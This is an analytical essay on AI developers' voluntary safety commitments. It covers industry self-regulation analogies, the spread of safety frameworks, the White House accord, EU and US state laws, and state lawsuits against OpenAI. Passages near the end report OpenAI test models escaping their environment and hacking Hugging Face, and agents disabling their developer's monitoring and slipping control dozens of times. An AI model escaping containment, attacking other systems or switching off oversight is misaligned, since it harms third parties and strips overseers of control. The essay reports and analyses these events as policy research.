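Inspectors can support voluntary reporting. According to Stoneturn's report, the NRC doesn't require operators to send it their quarterly performance data, but all of them do. NRC inspectors check the figures, and they would still be on site if an operator stopped reporting.

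It is harder to say how much credit INPO deserves. Every American plant came under both INPO and the NRC, so their effects can't be separated by comparing plants. Critics also dispute that the NRC was much of a threat to operators. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who*, based on the watchdog group's two-year investigation, concluded that the NRC had let significant safety problems persist for nearly twenty years. If so, either INPO achieved more by itself than King and Lenox suggest, or nuclear plants were less safe than the industry's admirers believe. The NRC may also have rarely had to act because operators feared that it might.

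### Why an unlikely adopter persuades more

Peer pressure inside INPO worked among companies that had already accepted the same system. Whether a reluctant company adopts a practice at all may depend on which of its peers have already adopted it. *The Nixon-in-China Effect* (Briscoe and Safford, 2008) studied how benefits for employees' domestic partners spread among Fortune 500 companies between 1990 and 2005. Activists wanted companies to offer these benefits to same-sex couples, which was very controversial at the time.

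Mainstream companies widely adopted partner benefits only after companies known for resisting activists had done so. Briscoe and Safford compare this to Richard Nixon's visit to China in 1972. Few people would have suspected Nixon of sympathy for communism, and other countries opened relations with China after his visit. When a company that normally resisted activists offered partner benefits, others could conclude that the benefits were no longer contentious, which they could not conclude when the company was one that often gave in to activists.

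In companies that were receptive to activism, an employee group campaigning for the benefits made adoption more likely. In mainstream companies, such a group made the company more responsive to what others had already done. Briscoe and Safford therefore see an earlier adoption as something campaigners inside a company can point to when their managers call the idea radical.

*Out of character*, a later study of the Fortune 500, similarly found that companies were more likely to create an executive post for corporate social responsibility after conservative-leaning chief executives at other companies had done so than after liberal-leaning ones had. The effect was stronger where shareholders were pressing companies on the subject.

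Neither study is an experiment, and the order of events could have another explanation. As public opinion shifts, the most resistant companies may give in shortly before everyone else does, even if nobody is copying them. The finding that employee groups made mainstream companies more responsive to earlier adopters fits Briscoe and Safford's explanation better, but it doesn't rule out the alternative.

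For AI, the finding suggests that a signature from Meta, which declined to sign the EU code, would do more to persuade the remaining developers than one from a company that routinely signs such commitments. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so few would be left to persuade once the resisters had changed their minds. The obstacle is also different, because partner benefits were contentious, whereas safety testing can take a month. A surprising adopter can make a practice less contentious, but the testing would take just as long.

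### How far AI resembles these industries

The table compares frontier AI with the two industries that have the most instructive programmes.

| | Chemicals under Responsible Care, 1990s | Nuclear power under INPO | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies taking part | 130 to 160 | Operators of about 65 plants | Six signed the latest White House accord |
| Competition between them | Normal | Limited by regulation | Intense |
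| Who checks their conduct | The companies themselves | INPO's reviewers and NRC inspectors | Mostly the companies, with some outside evaluators |
| Measures of harm | Toxic releases, which the law makes companies report | Radiation doses, unplanned shutdowns | No agreed measure |
| What happens to a company that falls short | Offers of help; no expulsions by 2000 | Pressure from peers, higher insurance costs, action by the NRC | Legal penalties in the EU; little behind the joint American pledges |

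The small number of AI developers should make cooperation easier. King and Lenox reason that a company as big as Du Pont suffers so much from its industry's bad reputation that it gains from improving that reputation, even if smaller companies contribute nothing. The same could be true of OpenAI or Google. AI developers also seem to share a reputation, at least in part. In 2026, a run of security incidents at a few of them preceded an accord that six companies signed.

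But shared reputation is a weaker motive than it looks, because pollution damages a company's reputation only if people notice. Fishermen who overfish soon run out of fish whether or not anyone notices. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can therefore help its members by changing what the public believes without reducing pollution. AI developers could likewise persuade the public that they are safer without becoming safer, and outsiders would find this harder to detect because most testing happens inside the companies.

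Competition is a bigger difference between nuclear operators and AI developers. Nuclear operators could let one another's experts into their plants partly because regulation limited competition between them. An AI developer that let a rival's engineers review its safety tests would show them some of its most valuable work. In *Safety is not proprietary*, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered the oil industry's commitment to changing its own safety culture even more crucial than better government oversight. Companies that compete as hard as AI developers do will find such a commitment harder to keep.

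Antitrust law is another obstacle because it often restricts the penalties that competing companies can agree to impose on each other. King and Lenox propose leaving the checking to "informed outsiders", who are independent enough to be fair and have enough access to find out what a company is doing. They suggest these could be government inspectors, private certifiers, or even journalists and campaigners with good data. Outside evaluators of AI models fit this description only to the extent that developers give them access.

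Nuclear operators must accept the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's full-time inspectors at their power plants. The European Commission can now enforce the AI Act, but no government keeps full-time inspectors at AI developers. If Short and Toffel's result applies to AI, this is a serious gap, because close surveillance was one of the conditions under which companies kept their commitments.

Inspectors also need something to measure. In 2008 American nuclear plants monitored the radiation exposure of 118,692 people, all in the same unit. Standard measures let outsiders compare plants with one another and from year to year, though they can still be too easy to satisfy. Stoneturn cites a 2006 government audit in which fewer than 1% of plants' performance indicators were below the top grade.

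A researcher who wanted to repeat King and Lenox's study on AI developers would first have to decide what to count. Results of safety evaluations are hard to compare because each company chooses which dangers to test for and how. Reported incidents are probably the closest equivalent to toxic releases, but a developer that watches its models closely will find and report more of them than one that doesn't, so the more careful company could easily appear less safe.

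## Do AI developers follow one another?

Nuclear executives raised their standards partly because their peers were watching. AI developers have no equivalent of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but each can read what the others publish, and the biggest ones often sign the same documents. Since 2023 they have copied one another's safety promises fairly quickly. Some have also written in exceptions that apply if a rival is less careful.

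### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, published one in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. Several more appeared around the Paris summit of February 2025. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates. By late 2025 at least 12 companies had a framework.

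OpenAI's framework appeared three months after Anthropic's and had the same basic design, in which a company tests for particular dangerous abilities and adds safeguards when a model reaches them. The similarity and the first few publication dates suggest imitation, but some of the resemblance may come from shared advice, because METR, a nonprofit evaluator, helped design the first frameworks. The UK government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, so OpenAI had a reason to publish something that autumn whatever Anthropic did.

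The frameworks published around the Paris summit look more like a response to a deadline than the result of companies copying each other. Five appeared within about a week of the summit, which was the date by which the Seoul signers had promised to publish. Copying alone would probably have spread them over a longer period. The summit also prompted action from companies that had already met the deadline. Google DeepMind updated its framework for the occasion, and OpenAI released a progress report.

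By the time of the Seoul summit, Anthropic and OpenAI had shown what a framework looked like, and governments used the Seoul text to ask other developers for something similar, a request that a deadline can't explain. The developers that published later were therefore following these two, but indirectly, through governments, and a company that published in February 2025 may not have cared what Anthropic thought of it.

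A common outside pressure, such as public alarm or the threat of a law, fits the dates less well. Every developer faced rising alarm about AI in 2023, yet Meta's framework came 17 months after Anthropic's. The threat of American regulation was falling when the Paris frameworks appeared, because President Trump had revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI three weeks earlier. Europe was an exception, because experts were then drafting the EU code. Their drafts required a framework, so a company that sold AI in Europe could expect to need one soon.

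I don't think any single cause explains these dates, because the causes reinforced one another.

 Imitation probably did most to shape the documents, while the summit deadline did most to settle when they came out.

Copying a framework is also easier than it sounds. The Seoul text let each company set its own limits, so a company could adopt another's format without its requirements. Outside raters have given the resulting frameworks very different scores. Wildeford noted that no two companies seemed to use the same name for theirs.

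Wildeford also describes how one company's practice can put pressure on others through the courts. When deciding whether a company was negligent, courts often look at what similar companies do. Once most developers test their models for a particular danger, a developer that doesn't is easier to sue. This pressure grows with each company that starts testing, and it affects even a company that doesn't care about its reputation.

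### When a rival is less careful

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

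These conditions are less strict than they look. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI's stood at 8, and a rival released an equally dangerous model at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. It would also have to show that the drop added little risk, but if anyone who wants the dangerous ability can already get it from the rival, a second source may well add little. So the condition is easiest to meet in the situation the clause is for. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one would determine how far the others could lower their safeguards.

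Anthropic wrote down this reasoning before OpenAI did. The October 2024 version of its policy allowed for lower safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Developers may therefore copy one another's exceptions as well as their commitments.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its revised policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and drops the earlier promise to pause if the company's own safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. This is a serious argument, but every developer can make it about the others, and it strongly favors the interests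 of a company that wants to continue development.

Competition has weakened older promises too. Google said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford writes that it officially dropped this promise in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford says the change may have been justified, but sees a pattern of companies making bold promises while the public is paying attention and quietly retreating when the market shifts.

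A clause that allows a company to lower its safeguards isn't evidence that it has done so. A conditional promise is also more honest than an unconditional one that the company would abandon under pressure, and OpenAI's clause at least requires it to announce the change. In Han and colleagues' model of pledges, many of the most successful players were careful only with partners who had also pledged. But in that model, players who cheat are slowed down. A developer that responds to a careless rival by lowering its own safeguards removes some of the rival's advantage, but exposes the public to two careless developers instead of one.

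### Talks on a common tester

If each developer's caution depends on the others', an obvious remedy is for one body to test them all. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. The Authority is private, but US brokerage firms generally have to belong to it, and it can fine or expel them.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. CNN traced the talks to Hassabis's essay and said they had begun before a wave of alarm about AI safety that September. If CNN is right, this is one of the better examples of developers responding to a peer, because a rival's proposal came before the loudest public pressure. But developers had been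 disclosing security incidents since the summer, and those incidents gave all three companies a reason to want a common tester even without the essay.

Other leaders made similar proposals within days of one another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted outside teams to have "employee-like access" to AI companies to check whether the companies were keeping their commitments. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, the House bill for federal oversight, which would require developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies let rivals test their models before release.

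Musk's version would be the hardest to carry out, because a developer would have to show unreleased work to the people most able to profit from it. A standards body avoids some of this problem if its staff don't work for a competitor. But testing alone may not change much. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers need to be part of a larger system, with standards for measurement, a way to tell outsiders about failed tests, and a duty to fix the problems that tests find. Without these, Bogen said, evaluations could become "a checkbox exercise".

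### The White House accord

Two weeks after the news of these talks, a broader group of companies signed a much shorter text. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" in the text's popular title just means AI, because that is President Trump's preferred name for the technology.

The idea for the pledge came from a developer. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, started thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*, combines Gold's account with one from Politico. At the dinner, which was for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and the idea came out of their conversation.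 Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and circulated a draft before a White House lunch on 29 September. Huang helped gather support among the guests.

All of this comes from unnamed sources, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. But Gold had three sources and Politico had five, and their accounts agree on the main points. Two of Politico's sources also said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

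The accord has four commitments, which Mascellino sets out in detail:

- **Controls.** Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and use. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and the company should make sure its models don't break into other systems.
- **An internal team.** It checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
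- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It assesses independently whether the controls work.
- **A committee of independent board members.** It receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. The text has no penalties, and at first it had no dates.

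Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch with six signers, but that was not enough to make either company sign. The two companies don't seem to object to safety promises as such, because both published safety frameworks in time for the Paris summit. Another possible reason is that both are best known in AI for selling computing power and access to other developers' models, but this doesn't explain much, since Nvidia mainly sells chips and still signed.

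Meta had refused the EU code, so its part in the accord is a small test of Briscoe and Safford's finding about unlikely adopters. The accord supports that finding weakly at best, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed every earlier joint pledge and hardly needed persuading, and Microsoft and Amazon stayed out.

Outside pressure may have mattered more than Zuckerberg's example. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The companies also had elections to consider. Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic-controlled Congress, despite their warm welcome at the White House. The prospect of legislation may also have played a part, since the idea began in a conversation with the Speaker of the House. But according to Duball, Johnson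 told reporters that consensus on AI law was "elusive", which does not sound like a threat to legislate.

### Dates, but no penalties

On 3 December 2026 the six companies met the government's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and agreed to the dates below (Stan, 2026, *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*). SpaceX took part in place of xAI, which it owns.

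| Commitment | What the companies agreed to do, and when |
|---|---|
| Controls | Announce a plan and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

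Common dates help because no company has to worry that it will pay for an auditor months before its rivals do. They also let outsiders check whether each company has an auditor by New Year's Day.

A company could still meet the dates without doing much, for example by hiring an auditor on 31 December, giving it a narrow task and waiting a year for the results. The promise on board committees is even weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to have" its committee meet by the end of January. The pledges remain voluntary, so a company that misses a date risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

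Opinions of the accord depend largely on what people compare it with. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that it lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Both can be right, since an outside auditor is better than none, but the company being audited decides what the auditor sees.

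### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, after the accord but before its deadlines, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

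OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents, but Google and Meta signed only the American one, and Microsoft signed only the French one. If developers simply followed one another, the same companies should have signed both. Who hosts the signing may matter as much as who else signs. A company that wants the goodwill of the US government has an obvious reason to attend a ceremony with the president, and less reason to sign a declaration that the US government has stayed out of.

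### Who sets the level of a joint promise?

Anthropic's leaders have long hoped for what they call a "race to the top", in which one developer adopts a stricter practice and its rivals match it to avoid looking careless. The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence that this can happen. In September 2023 only Anthropic had one, and just over two years later at least a dozen developers did.

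A more pessimistic view is that a shared agreement contains only what the least willing signer will accept. Zuckerberg came close to saying this when he told reporters that the accord was one "that the whole industry could come to". Its contents fit this view fairly well. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had already accepted the safety chapter of the EU code, which requires them to report serious incidents to a public authority. Meta, which drafted the accord, had not accepted that chapter, and the passages of the accord quoted in the press contain no such requirement.

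Suppose that five developers would each agree to 20 days of testing per model, and a sixth would agree to only 5. An agreement that all six would sign requires 5 days each, or 30 in total, while a stricter one for the five alone requires 100. The stricter agreement could lose its advantage if the sixth developer uses the 15 days it saves to get ahead and the other five start looking for exceptions in their own policies that would let them test less.

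Companies that want to head off a law have another reason to prefer the weaker text. Experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that a pledge prevents a law only if nearly the whole industry joins, so a drafter with that aim should care more about how many companies sign than about what they promise.

But the least willing signer can't fully explain the weak texts. The Paris Call did not include Google and Meta, yet it was still vague about testing and did not mention risk limits. The accord went from a dinner conversation to a signature in about a week, which left very little time to agree on details. It went further than its predecessors in one respect, since the Seoul signers had promised only to consider outside tests as appropriate, while the accord calls for an outside auditor without that qualification. However, it dropped the Seoul promise to stop when the risk is too high.

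A weak accord can also become stricter after everyone has signed it. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called this one "a start", and within ten weeks it had dates. But the government's task force convened the meeting that produced them, so this is poor evidence that the companies would have tightened the accord by themselves. The audits will be a better test, because each company will decide how much access to give its auditor, and the accord doesn't require it to match the most generous of the six. If one company opens its training runs to its auditor and the rest then do the same, that will be hard to explain except as a race to the top.

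## Does law, or the threat of it, bring developers to commit?

The Seoul summit's deadline prompted several safety frameworks, and a government task force obtained dates for the White House accord, both without a law. A law can compel developers to test their models or publish their policies. Companies can also prepare for a law before it takes effect, or offer a pledge in the hope that legislators will drop a proposed one.

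These three effects are easy to confuse, because any of them could lead a company to publish a safety framework a month before a legal deadline. Looking at what companies do after a bill fails would help distinguish them. A company that had been preparing for the law, or had made a pledge to prevent it, could then stop testing. One that kept testing must have had some other motive.

### The European code

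The EU's AI Act is the strongest case of compulsion so far, since its duties apply to companies whether or not they sign the code of practice. Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, the French developer Mistral AI, and many smaller companies. The total overstates support for safety testing, because the code's safety chapter concerns only the most advanced models, and companies that don't build any gave up very little by accepting it.

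xAI signed only the safety chapter. It considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, Outlook Business (2025) reported, so testing was apparently not what it objected to.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and goes far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews (2025). The complaint about uncertainty is surprising, because legal certainty was supposed to be one of the main benefits of signing. If Kaplan is right that the code goes beyond the Act, then every signer accepted more than the law requires, and the law alone can't explain why they signed. They may have accepted the extra duties in return for lighter scrutiny. If he is wrong, Meta has to do much the same work as the signers and has gained only some freedom in how to document it.

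TechInformed noted that the first list of signers included no Chinese companies. The AI Act also covers Chinese models on the European market, so a legal duty to manage risks evidently isn't enough to make a company sign a document about it.

Published policies changed less than one might expect when the EU AI Act's duties took effect in August 2025. The biggest Western developers already had safety frameworks by then, and the first of these predated the Act.

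Later revisions don't closely follow the law's timing either. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, six months after the duties began. OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, the month the Commission gained its enforcement powers. But in July, models OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, attributes the rewrite to that breakout.

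The Act may have more effect on how long these practices last than it had on when they started. Developers can withdraw a voluntary framework at any time, but the Act requires them to manage the risks of their most advanced models for as long as they offer them in Europe. It's too early to say how firmly the Commission will enforce this requirement, because it has had the power to do so for only four months.

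### What the American state laws require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, was the first state law specifically about frontier AI safety and transparency. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. Brookings describes the law as an attempt to make years of voluntary commitments enforceable by the state.

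Under SB 53, a company writes its own framework, which the state can then enforce. This gives the company a reason to follow its framework, but also a reason to write a vaguer one. Promising 20 days of testing for every model creates a legal risk whenever a launch is running late, while promising "appropriate" testing creates much less. Anthropic's revision came a month after SB 53 took effect, although the company gave competition as the reason.

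Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the state's attorney general, which is much looser oversight than the close surveillance that Short and Toffel found helpful.

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) is more hopeful about the law's division of labour, in which companies design their safety practices and government bodies verify their claims about those practices. But California is still in the early stages of implementing this, and has to work out how detailed the frameworks should be and which companies the law should cover. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also defends transparency as a starting point, arguing that AI changes faster than detailed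 rules can.

The state laws are modest partly because the tougher proposals failed. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found that the state laws that passed were those mirroring what companies already did. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and the newer bills in California, New York and Illinois left that requirement out.

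California's legislators added an outside evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. The first version of New York's RAISE Act also had such a requirement, but it was dropped after fierce opposition. Instead, both laws now require developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the technology industry's lobbying had weakened SB 53. Illinois, however, has since made outside evaluation compulsory.

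| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | The Act doesn't require it, but the code does unless an exemption applies |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers disclose whether they used it |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 | Developers disclose whether they used it |
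| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Compulsory |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | A bill in the House of Representatives since July 2026 | Compulsory, with evaluators working inside the company |

A law that copies what companies already do shouldn't change their conduct much when it takes effect. Anthropic proposed a transparency framework to legislators while the states were debating their bills. So part of the resemblance between company policies and state laws comes from companies influencing legislators, and a researcher who saw only the resemblance could easily conclude that the laws had shaped the policies.

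The laws probably matter most for companies that wouldn't otherwise have published a safety framework. A large developer that enters the market in 2027 with no interest in safety will need one to operate in California. The early signers of voluntary commitments had already adopted frameworks before the law required them.

### Preparing for a law

Companies often respond to a law before anyone can enforce it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. The studies cover "responsible AI", a broad label for work on fairness, privacy, safety and explaining what a model does.

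In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers didn't see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. Later studies found much more awareness. American and British practitioners often said they first became interested when their company introduced a policy or when public debate picked up. Practitioners in the EU were consistently more aware and often cited regulation, especially the EU's data-protection law. Privacy, which is protected by some of the strongest laws, came first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns.

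This is decent evidence that laws already in force affect what practitioners care about. But the regions also differ in culture, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of law. Practitioners in Germany, for example, pointed to the country's tradition of workers' councils.

The evidence on forthcoming laws comes mostly from practitioners' accounts of how they persuaded their managers. They described using these laws, such as the AI Act, to present responsible AI work as a condition of doing business rather than an optional ethical exercise. This worked particularly well in companies with established legal and compliance departments. Forthcoming laws may therefore have much of their effect through employees who already wanted more testing and now have an argument that managers take seriously.

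Companies often didn't follow up with money and staff. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention companies giving this work a lower priority than the rest of AI development. A few studies looked at finance, healthcare and human resources, where laws on privacy and discrimination already apply. Companies there often made fairness testing a formal requirement, but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it.

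Deng and colleagues compare this with how employers responded to US laws against workplace discrimination. Employers set up human resources procedures that courts accepted as signs of good faith, even where their treatment of workers hadn't changed. A frontier developer could do something similar by publishing a long framework, appointing a safety committee and giving its testers two days to evaluate a model.

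The review can't show how large the effect of regulation is. Only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments. Interviews were the most common method, with an average of 27 participants, and an engineer being interviewed may not know why senior managers approved a budget. Awareness also grew in the years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when interest in AI was rising everywhere, including places with no new law.

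Most of the studies also dealt with older kinds of AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Checking a hiring system for bias is quite different from checking whether a model can help someone build a weapon. But both require a company to pay skilled people to look for reasons to delay its own product, so I expect the staffing problem to appear at frontier developers too.

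### A government review that became voluntary

In spring 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, the White House considered stronger federal oversight. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which such models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". According to CSIS, this was the first time the second Trump administration had explored government review of models before release.

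In the same period, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models.

The order President Trump signed on 2 June made the review voluntary. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that federal agencies create a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to fall under the scheme. The developer of such a model can then give government evaluators access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The developer doesn't need a licence, and the government can't block the release.

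These events fit the idea that the companies' cooperation helped prevent a compulsory review. But the administration had opposed AI regulation since it took office, so it might have chosen a voluntary scheme whatever the companies did.

A voluntary review can still be hard to refuse. Frontier developers sell to federal agencies, defence contractors and banks, and Tech Times suggests that those customers may trust a company more if it takes part. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government also issued an export-control directive that barred people who weren't US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. Developers deciding whether to cooperate could see that the government could restrict a model without waiting for Congress.

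The government may soon take on a larger role. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported on 4 October that the task force that got dates for the White House accord has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the federal government's responsibility for them. If the 120 days began that day, the report is due on 1 February 2027, one day after the last of the accord's deadlines. The timing may be a coincidence, but it gives the signers a good reason to have progress to show by then.

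### Why would a company ask for a law?

OpenAI's position on regulation has changed several times. In 2023 it openly supported licences for powerful models, according to CSIS. It later opposed SB 53. On 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face hack, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, and Constantin describes it as the first major developer to do so. Rubio-Licht reported that in September it backed the FRONTIER Act, which has support from both parties.

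This support could be sincere even if OpenAI cares only about its own interests. A law gets developers out of the prisoner's dilemma over pledges because it binds their competitors too. A company that wants to spend a month on testing, but fears that its competitors won't, has good reason to ask for such a law.

A less flattering explanation is that a company that expects a law would rather help write it. OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, which would close a gap. The state had said the Hugging Face hack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. But OpenAI also proposed a narrow definition of the incidents developers would have to watch for, covering conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential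 information.

Under that definition, a model that switched off its developer's own monitoring would probably not count, since no other organisation would have lost anything. OpenAI has reported that some of its internal agents were able to do this. However, it also asked for stronger protections against models that get around a developer's internal controls. Its proposal would make the law stricter than it is now, but OpenAI would have influenced where the limits are.

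Companies may also want a federal law to escape state laws. The White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 called for a light national framework that would override existing and future state AI laws. A developer subject to rules in California, New York and Illinois might well prefer a single set, particularly if Congress is likely to be more lenient.

The FRONTIER Act is an odd choice for a company with that aim, because it would require developers to accept outside evaluators, which neither California nor New York does. OpenAI might expect Congress to remove this requirement, as California's legislature did, and pass a weaker law with OpenAI's endorsement. Or it might already plan to bring in outside evaluators, in which case the law would require little change at OpenAI and much more at its rivals.

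These explanations imply different behaviour later. If OpenAI wants outside evaluation for its own sake, it should object if Congress removes the requirement, and it should support states that follow Illinois. If it mainly wants to be free of state laws, it should keep supporting the bill without the requirement, as long as the bill overrides those laws. Supporting the bill has so far required very little of OpenAI, since the bill is still a proposal.

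### Can a state punish a broken promise?

A state may not need an AI law to hold a developer to its promises, because ordinary consumer law forbids companies to deceive the public. Florida was the first state to try this. In June 2026 it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT, seeking up to $10,000 per violation under its deceptive practices law, PPC Land (2026) reported.

California's suit of 16 November 2026 relates more closely to safety testing. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegations that OpenAI assured the public it had strong safeguards while ignoring its own policies, and that it had evidence its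 protections couldn't contain the models it was building. According to the complaint, OpenAI also told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. It said that since the hack it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards.

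Whether a broken promise counts as deception depends a lot on its wording. "We monitor all our agents" is a statement of fact, so the case is fairly simple if it's false. "We will test every model before release" is harder, because a company may have meant it and later changed its plans. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to prove false. California's case seems strongest where the state can show that OpenAI described safeguards as effective despite having evidence that they weren't.

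The court may never have to rule on OpenAI's promises. California also argues that the company's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers the public, and the state could win on that argument even if OpenAI had promised nothing. That win would put pressure on developers to test more safely, but it wouldn't make their pledges more binding.

The size of the penalty is also uncertain. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, but if each of a million misled customers counted as one, it would owe $2.5 billion. The court orders that the state is seeking could matter more than the fines. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that the state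 wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it give up any profits from the practices in question.

States can also get binding commitments by bargaining. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it needed clearance from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Bonta signed a binding agreement with OpenAI whose security commitments included an internal committee to review each model's safety. The agreement didn't prevent the Hugging Face hack, but it shows that a developer may accept binding duties when it needs something from the state.

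The suit may affect what other developers are willing to disclose. Boone notes that Bonta used OpenAI's own publications against it, including its report that agents had disabled monitoring and a study that found more capable models harder to supervise. A lawyer at a rival company could reasonably conclude that publishing such findings is dangerous. But California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, so disclosing less also carries a legal risk.

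That risk applies mainly to companies already under investigation. Other companies can most easily avoid a claim of deception by making fewer or vaguer promises. A law can prevent this only if it specifies what a safety framework must contain, so California's decision about how detailed the frameworks must be could matter as much as the outcome of its lawsuit.

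## Can employees change what a developer commits to?

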